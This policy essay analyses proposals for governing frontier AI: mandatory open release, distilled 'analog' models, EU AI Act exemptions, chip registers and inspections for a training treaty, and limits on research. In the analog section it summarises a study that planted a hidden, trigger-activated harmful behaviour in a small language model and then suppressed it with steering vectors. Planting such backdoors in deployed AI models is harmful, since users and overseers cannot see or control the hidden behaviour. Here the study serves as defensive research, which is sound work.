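Nearly all the frontier AI frameworks examined in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, require developers to protect their weights from unauthorised access. This requirement conflicts with mandatory open release unless it ends on the release date. Protection is still useful until then, because theft of the weights before the regulator had finished its tests would defeat the exception.

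### Trade secrets and copyright

American courts treat trade secrets as property, so companies would argue that a duty to publish takes their property without compensation. Monsanto made a similar claim about its pesticide data, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data that Monsanto submitted knowing the government might disclose it. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public.

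A mandate would be easier to defend if it applied only to models trained after it became law, because developers would know the terms before spending any money. A government might have to buy existing frontier models to open them, which would be expensive. Nobel and colleagues note that courts may treat code and weights as protected speech, which limits a government's power to suppress them. A company could also use this protection to argue that forcing it to release its weights is compelled speech.

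Copyright is a separate problem for an open-release mandate. Documenting training data helps copyright holders sue the developer, as Nobel and colleagues point out, and a small project can't survive a lawsuit that a large company treats as a routine cost. In November 2025 a Munich court held, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, that song lyrics which OpenAI's model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A mandate could therefore require a developer in that position to break copyright law by publishing its weights.

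Legislators could protect developers from copyright claims over anything the law required them to publish, but authors would then bear the cost. Nobel and colleagues discuss a compulsory licence like the one for streaming music, under which rights-holders have to allow training in return for a standard fee. They warn that it would be complicated to run and might pay creators too little. Still, a compulsory licence seems to fit a mandate better than the alternatives, since a state that compels publication can hardly leave developers to negotiate with millions of authors.

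### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues avoid much of this by leaving the frontier model closed. Within one to three months of deploying it, the company would have to publish an "analog" with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The analog would have a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives. The company would then train it to imitate the large model's outputs, a process called distillation. It would publish the analog's weights, the training scripts or equivalent documentation, and a general description of the data, under a permissive licence. Regulators could fine a company that refused, or suspend its future releases.

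The idea is that researchers could find faults and fixes in the small model, and the company could apply them to the large one. The main evidence comes from steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to change its behaviour. Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger had produced the hidden behaviour almost every time, and the translated vector cut this to less than 5% of the time. Andrew Lee and colleagues moved vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for the larger model.

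These results are encouraging, but the larger model was never more than eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas the mandate relies on transfer between models that differ in size by a factor of 20 to 200. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at the largest scale, and this is the behaviour that most worries supporters of a ban. All four authors, including Oozeer, work for Martian, an AI company, so independent tests on much larger models would be valuable.

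They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. This looks too low. Their budget includes 5,700 chip-hours for the analog's main training run. On H100s at 40% of full speed, that is enough for about 170 billion tokens, but the analog is supposed to use the same data as the frontier model. Training it on the 20 trillion tokens from the earlier example would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 670,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.3 million. A frontier developer could still easily afford this, since it is 1.6% of the $83 million for the frontier model's main run.

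An analog might not stay harmless and unprofitable as frontier models grow. At 5% of the size of Kimi K3, an analog would have 140 billion parameters, which is still a large model. Upadhyay and colleagues say that analogs would be too weak to compete with the originals, but also that distillation can shrink very large models with less than a 2% loss of capability. If analogs kept that much capability, companies would be right to fear for their sales. A fixed cap on parameters or a test of capability would be safer than limiting analogs to a percentage of the original's size.

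The proposal fits well with licensing, because a regulator could make the analog a condition of approval. It would do much less to address Howard's concern about power, since the company would still have the only copy of the best model.

### The EU's exemptions

The EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, comes closest to an existing incentive for open release. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Developers of qualifying open models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

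To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. It can require attribution, or require people who pass the model on to use the same terms, but it can't otherwise restrict use. This excludes many models that companies advertise as open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer must not monetise the model. The Commission lets developers verify users' identities for safety, provided they don't discriminate unfairly. This could be a useful precedent for a mandate.

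The exemptions don't apply above the Act's "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example falls below it and can qualify. The company planning a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same duties as a closed developer even if it published its weights, including assessing and reducing the model's risks. The EU therefore encourages openness only below the frontier, much as the combined proposal would, but leaves the choice to the developer.

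The exemptions only weakly encourage open release. If the paperwork cost a company €1 million a year, the company would still be better off keeping a model closed whenever that brought in more than €1 million a year in extra profit. The exemptions mostly help universities, non-profits and companies that had already decided to publish. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules, which makes the exemptions more valuable, but it can't fine anyone for keeping a model closed.

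## Can a limit on training be enforced across borders?

No authority can fine China or the United States for breaking a treaty, as the EU can fine a company for breaking its rules. A treaty limiting training would therefore last only if each country expected to catch the other cheating and had a credible response. Supporters of a ban rely on tracking the large amount of specialised hardware that frontier training needs, and the MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for doing so.

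### Counting the chips

Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and server assembly to a registered data centre. They can recognise an AI chip by its large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits, so they wouldn't need to track phone chips. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Like chip design and manufacturing, memory production is concentrated, with two or three companies making nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

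Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, report its location and serial numbers, and move it to a declared site if necessary. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen its destruction, because otherwise a government could claim that working chips were broken and send them to a secret data centre.

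The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, and an appendix by Scher and colleagues in effect concedes this by allowing two years for the smallest clusters.

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it | Useful ways for foreign governments to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
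| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informants |

Most of the world's AI chips are at a few very large sites, so inspectors could account for most of them quickly. But a treaty would also have to cover the rest. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

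The longer a limit on training is delayed, the more computing power its enforcement will have to cover. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the world buys roughly as much AI computing power every nine months as in all the years before.

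### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared site with 100,000 chips could in principle reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so occasional visits could easily miss a violation. The MIRI draft therefore calls for continuous checks, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights, which takes much faster connections than answering customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore fit slow network cables so that the site could run models but not train large ones. They could also make the operator log its work, then rerun a sample themselves to see whether the results match the log. If they still weren't sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

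The cable method works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time attempting tasks and the chips need to exchange updates less often. Developers now do much more of it than they did a few years ago. Secure hardware built into the chips to report what they are doing would work better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a competent government, plus one or two years to retrofit existing chips.

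Military and intelligence data centres are another weak point. No government wants foreign inspectors in them, so the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Governments probably won't sign without this concession, but it also makes those sites the obvious place for a secret project.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines and waste heat are visible from space. A government might disguise a data centre as another site that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter or desalination plant, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to those too. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws only 0.7 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. To find it, foreign governments would need sales records, spies or a tip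 from someone who worked there. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If foreign governments have five independent ways of finding a secret site, each with a 30% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost two years to complete the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example, and over two years the chance of detection rises to 97%. The true chance is probably lower, because a government that hides a site carefully from satellites will also choose its staff carefully, but the risk of being caught would still be large.

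Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the inspectors learn, but neither could insist on entering a building.

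### Diplomacy, sanctions and force

Enforcement under the MIRI draft begins with a formal complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The council can then demand extra monitoring, order the government to give up chips, or call for sanctions. If these fail, or in an emergency, any party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

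Diplomacy is the safest response, but five days is a long time if a large site can break the limit in an afternoon, and the delay gives the violator time to copy the weights. Sanctions are even slower. They helped bring Iran to an agreement in 2015, but decades of them did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sanctions on a small country would cost other countries little, but sanctions on China or the United States would damage the whole world economy, and either country would veto sanctions against itself in the UN Security Council.

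Sabotage avoids an open attack if it works as planned. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the US and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced them, and the worm also spread to computers far outside the country.

Military force has worse dangers. The attacker might be wrong, as the United States was in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. This mistake would be easier to make with AI, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that runs legal models when seen from outside. The attacker might also be too late. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys equipment that takes years to replace, but a finished model fits on a few storage drives, and a copy kept elsewhere would survive an attack on the data centre.

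Above all, the target might retaliate. Under the draft, parties promise not to treat a "measured" protective action as a provocation, and the attacker has to publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. These rules might restrain a careful attacker, but they would do little to calm a nuclear-armed government whose data centres had just been attacked, especially one that had never signed the treaty.

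Threats of force are believable against small and medium-sized countries, but much less so between the US and China. If one of those two cheated, the other would most likely leave the treaty and resume the AI race. That threat might deter a government that wanted the treaty to last, but carrying it out would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

### How better algorithms wear down the limit

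All of this assumes that dangerous training needs a lot of chips. Algorithmic efficiency steadily weakens that assumption. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a model that takes C₀ today will take

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall each year, which would reduce 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. That is close to the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier, for which Epoch AI researchers gave a range of five to fourteen months:

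| Compute halves every | What 10²⁴ FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²² |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²¹ |

Eight months is still a reasonable central figure, but it is based on language models released up to 2023. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the current pace could be faster.

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, then in a little under four and a half years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft allows without permission. By then, the secret cluster of 1,000 chips that needed almost two years to match a 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about a week, leaving inspectors far less time to notice it.

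Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same Epoch AI research. Lowering a treaty's limits every year could offset gradual progress, but a jump might come without warning.

Supporters therefore want to slow the research as well. Even if they slowed it so much that the compute needed for a given capability halved only every four years, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² after about 27 years. For the limit to last the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested, the compute needed could halve no more than once every twelve years, 18 times slower than the central estimate. The parties could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor computers that ordinary people own.

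The book's supporters accept much of this. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of the book's online supplement, answers "No" and expects that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody would evade the ban. It proposes using the time a ban provides to develop biotechnology that makes human researchers much more intelligent, so that they could get superintelligence right on the first attempt. This plan is very speculative and would take decades, whereas the arithmetic suggests that chip monitoring alone would provide only a few years.

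### What earlier treaties check

Nuclear inspections are the usual model. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its record shows that inspectors can watch a large industry closely for decades. But a limit on AI training is harder to maintain, because the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. The amount of plutonium the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, 8 kilograms, doesn't shrink like that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, which exempts the US and China, the two countries where an AI treaty would most need inspections.

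The Cold War missile treaties are a closer match, because the superpowers inspected each other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. But those inspectors were counting large objects, whereas enforcing a limit on training would require knowing what computers were being used for. China has never accepted limits or inspections of this kind on its nuclear forces.

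Chemical plants may be the best comparison for data centres, since the same plant can make either fertiliser or weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the convention's voting rule makes one hard to block. Most governments also had little use for the weapons they gave up, but they do have uses for AI chips.

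The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This is evidence that a large secret project may stay hidden for years, though it also supports paying attention to defectors. AI training is easier to check because it needs traceable chips, but small-scale work on algorithms is about as hard to check as biological research.

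The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful precedent. Countries report what they produce and may not trade the chemicals with non-members. Nobody inspects their factories, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists noticed that levels of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were falling too slowly. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped. Secret AI training can't be detected this way because it leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. The protocol also had the advantage that industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, while narrow AI is only a partial substitute for a more capable general model. The MIRI draft borrows the protocol's best incentive to join by letting members trade AI chips with each other, with a presumption against sales to non-members.

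### Koonin's case against controls on development

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, accepts in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders. He argues that they can't control its development worldwide, for three reasons.

AI training is too hard to detect for a limit to be enforced across borders. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials, and biological ones at least need DNA that suppliers can screen. But the main methods of AI are public, the chips can be bought, and anyone can copy a model in seconds. Koonin writes that a bedroom or a bunker can be a laboratory, and that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.

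Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice. He points to the climate treaties, whose members missed or revised their targets, and expects worse compliance with an AI agreement because AI brings military power as well as money. In his view, democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states cheated. Finally, he considers a ban politically unsustainable because doctors, farmers, teachers and everyone else who benefits from AI would oppose it.

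The bedroom claim is wrong about frontier models today. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s, which few people could afford, would need more than twelve years. Renting the chips would cost about $9 million at the prices used earlier, and the cloud company would notice a customer of that size. It could ask what the customer was doing, measure the traffic between the chips, and refuse service. Koonin overlooks the hardware that software depends on, and Scher and colleagues had already explained in 2025 how to track it.

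However, he will probably become right if algorithms keep improving. His point about copying already matters, because no inspection can recover weights that have spread.

Koonin's argument from self-interest is better, though it proves less than he wants. The Montreal Protocol fits his rule that countries comply when they give up little by doing so, but by controlling who gets chips, a treaty can change how much they give up. An AI treaty would also not require trusting authoritarian states, since American inspectors would be inside Chinese data centres, though China would first have to agree to admit them. The benefits of AI are a political obstacle to a ban, but the public would lose much less than he implies if existing models stayed in use.

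Koonin would rather require American laboratories to keep records for a government examiner, strengthen defences, keep the US ahead, and seek narrow agreements on threats such as AI-designed biological weapons. These measures are sensible if a ban is impossible. But if superintelligence would escape anyone's control, the US building it first would not help much. Koonin notes that a Hoover colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of arms control and favours a US-China détente built on AI arms control.

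### Are the United States and China willing?

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit with no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

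The November meeting in Shenzhen went a little further. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

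These steps resemble the opening stages of MIRI's route to a treaty, but none of them limits training or lets anyone count chips. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), negotiators kept American export controls on chips out of the September talks. The White House says that both governments will now refer to AI as "super intelligence", which would make a treaty banning superintelligence awkward to draft.

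On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. That version would leave more room for domestic American rules, but a treaty limiting training would conflict with both.

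Chip restrictions are worsening relations between the US and China. Days before the speech, the US moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new limits to test the détente. Export controls give American officials useful practice in tracing chips, but they also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that foreigners can't monitor.

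The gap in computing power affects the incentives of the United States and China to agree to a limit on training. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This figure compares two sites, not two countries, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Under an equal limit, the United States would give up an existing lead, while China would mostly give up the hope of gaining one. China might therefore find a treaty more attractive, and an American president who thinks the US is winning will see little reason to sign one. If the gap closes, the US might become more interested, but it would also have less control over the chip supply.

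Britain is trying a larger forum, the G20. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Carrying out those checks could train some of the inspectors a treaty would need. But the proposal is a set of principles with no announced limit on training. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump could block anything stronger.

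### Would a licence hold up any better?

A country can enforce a licence at home with search warrants, fines and prison sentences, without foreign inspectors. The weakness of a national licence is that developers can leave. Koonin warns that a laboratory that disliked its supervisor could "relocate, distribute, or open-source".

Moving a training run abroad is much easier than moving a whole company, whose staff, investors and customers mostly stay where they are. The 6 × 10²⁵ run needs about 20,000 H100s for three months, and a data centre in the Gulf could provide them while the researchers stayed in California. A licence should therefore apply to the company and to anything it sells, wherever it does the training. Few developers would give up the American market to avoid an inspection. The US could also refuse to export chips to countries that host unlicensed runs, much as Belfield's certification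 plan would.

Neither measure does much about a foreign developer that doesn't need American customers. A US regulator can stop American companies from selling access to an unlicensed Chinese model, but once the weights are online it can't realistically stop people from downloading them. So licensing is easier to enforce than a ban mainly because it attempts less. To prevent anyone from building a particular system, licensing countries would need the same chip register and willingness to punish outsiders that a ban would need.

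### Checking that a company has released its best model

An open-source mandate looks easy to enforce without sending inspectors abroad, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model. A regulator could run the same prompts on the published version and the one the company sells, and investigate if the outputs differed.

An undisclosed model is much harder to find. A company could publish a decent model, keep a better one for its own research, and tell the regulator that the remaining computing was used for experiments. Suppose it runs 20,000 H100s for a year, or about 175 million chip-hours, and publishes a model that took 42 million. The other 133 million might have been used to serve customers, run failed experiments, or train three more models of the same size. To find out, officials would need the workload logs and resident inspectors that a training ban requires, or an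 employee willing to tell them.

If the US made its companies publish their models and China didn't, Chinese laboratories could download every American model and keep their own best work private. An agreement requiring both countries to publish would still reward whichever side secretly held something back. To enforce it, each government would have to prove that the other had an unpublished model on its computers, which is harder than finding a building full of chips.

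## Can research itself be restricted?

Better methods let smaller, less visible training runs reach the same capability, so the MIRI draft restricts research too. Scher and colleagues also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need so little computing power that counting chips would be pointless. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop superintelligence. They are probably right about a ban lasting decades, but a pause of two or three years could do without the restrictions, since the parties could lower the FLOP limits as methods improved.

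### Four kinds of restricted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- methods of training a model across many scattered sites, or of getting around the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list partly because a more efficient chip uses less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

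A Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would class restricted work as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and shared it with the division. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could also propose new categories as the field changed. It would need that power, but a researcher starting a three-year project couldn't be sure the project would stay legal.

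The word "significantly" will be hard to apply. If a student found a way to cut training compute by 5%, nobody would call it a step towards superintelligence, but fourteen such improvements together would halve the compute. The division would fail to restrict that combined reduction if it allowed each improvement, but banning them all would ban a good deal of ordinary computer science.

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

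They also think money could help. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, which is less than 5% of what private investors put into AI in 2024 and looks cheap compared with pursuing them.

### How inspectors would check

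The fullest account of how to enforce such rules is Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which leaves open what research to ban. Scher assumes that researchers need chips to test most ideas, that few people can advance the frontier, that AI will do more of the work, and that making the research a crime would put most people off. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

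- Eight target secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Among them are automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and review of research before it starts and before publication.
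- Five check what declared chips are doing, for example by looking for new methods in training code or for AI models that are themselves doing banned research.
- Three try to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are most likely to expose a secret project. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks of code and of what AI models are working on, because software can report a violation without showing inspectors everything else. Scher also rates reviewing training code highly. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but would be caught if it tried to use it in a large monitored data centre.

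A whistleblower program is also among the easiest measures to set up. Scher models the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no fine from which to reward informants, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. They would also need to provide asylum, which the MIRI draft already offers.

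Some of the other mechanisms are much less convincing. The CIA and NSA give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these reliably catch liars. Software that records everything a researcher types would help a repressive government as much as an inspector. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse such tools to suppress dissent or legitimate research, but argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Even if they are right, the potential for misuse is a reason to choose the less intrusive checks first.

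Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every 7 to 67 years instead of every eight months. For a ban to last eighty years, the halving time would have to be at least twelve years, so effort would have to fall below about 6% of its previous level.

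But progress rarely slows in proportion to effort, because the people who remain can concentrate on the best ideas. If progress varies with the square root of effort, 1% of the effort produces 10% of the progress. The halving time would then be less than seven years even at the optimistic end of Scher's range. Research restrictions could still extend a ban from a few years to a few decades, which is a large gain, but probably not to eighty years.

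### Few researchers, small experiments

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would need 50 full-time interviewers to interview each of the 5,000 for a day twice a year. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences on the same schedule would take 700, which is also manageable.

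The small number of leading researchers also makes a prohibition easier to evade. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of compute to build a frontier model. A government could hide a team of that size much more easily than it could hide the tens of thousands who worked on Soviet biological weapons. It could also train new people who were not on any list.

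Researchers need little hardware to find new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used in the original experiments behind 36 improvements that developers adopted in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could keep sixteen without monitoring. At full speed, sixteen H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper, about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in about 40 minutes.

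These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real work took more compute. But researchers with few chips would waste less. Barnett also found that the compute used in such experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, as much as the draft's limit for a whole training run.

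A better reason to think that chip controls would slow research is that some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such improvements could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers from an older design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Without a large cluster, a small secret laboratory that found a good idea might therefore be unable to tell how good it was, and might get little benefit from it.

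AI systems that can do research weaken both assumptions. Anyone with a model's weights can copy it, so a secret project could run copies instead of recruiting scarce experts who might talk. An open model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s, so a hidden cluster of 100 chips could run about five copies, each working on many tasks at once. Kimi K3 may not be good enough to replace a frontier researcher, but a later open model could be.

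Scher accepts that secret data centres become much more dangerous once AI can do the research, because a cheat then needs only chips. One of the paper's suggestions is to prevent such models from being built, perhaps by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would also make the models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses. Inspectors can, however, read everything an AI model writes on a monitored chip without invading a person's privacy. But a treaty that relied mainly on watching people would already be a poor fit for the way AI companies work, and the fit is getting worse.

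### How earlier restrictions fared

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research before, with mixed results.

| Research | Who restricted it, and how | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1940 | Physicists, urged on by Leo Szilard, withheld results from journals | Yes, for the few years that mattered |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1946 | US Congress made weapons data secret by default | Partly; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
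| Encryption, 1950s to 2000 | The US government treated it as a weapon and required export licences | No; strong encryption spread worldwide |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Biologists paused some experiments, then agreed safety rules at Asilomar, California | Mostly, but Soviet scientists carried on |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | Virologists agreed to a 60-day pause | Yes, and they extended it to about a year |
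| Experiments that make viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | The US government paused its funding | For work that depended on federal money |

In the most striking success, Szilard and his fellow physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses this history to argue that research secrecy can matter. But the physicists were a small group who feared the same enemy, and they were also lucky that the Germans got the measurement wrong.

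After the war, secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American programme, from building an atomic bomb. It may have slowed other countries, but the difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably slowed them more, since someone who knew how a bomb worked still needed one of these materials to build it.

Encryption is a closer match for AI research, because it is software with enormous commercial value. In 1976 and 1977 academics published methods that let strangers communicate securely, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program online. American companies complained that they had to sell weaker products abroad while foreign rivals did not. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export controls. AI creates the same commercial pressure against controls, though frontier models need scarce chips, which encryption never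 needed.

Biologists managed their pauses because they could agree on which experiments to stop, and because most of them depended on a few public funders. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so cutting government grants would have little effect. The bird flu pause is still encouraging, since it shows that competing scientists will sometimes stop dangerous work without a law. But it lasted only a year, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars.

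*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed such reports.

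Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who say the NSA is considering sweeping limits on companies' research. The options include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

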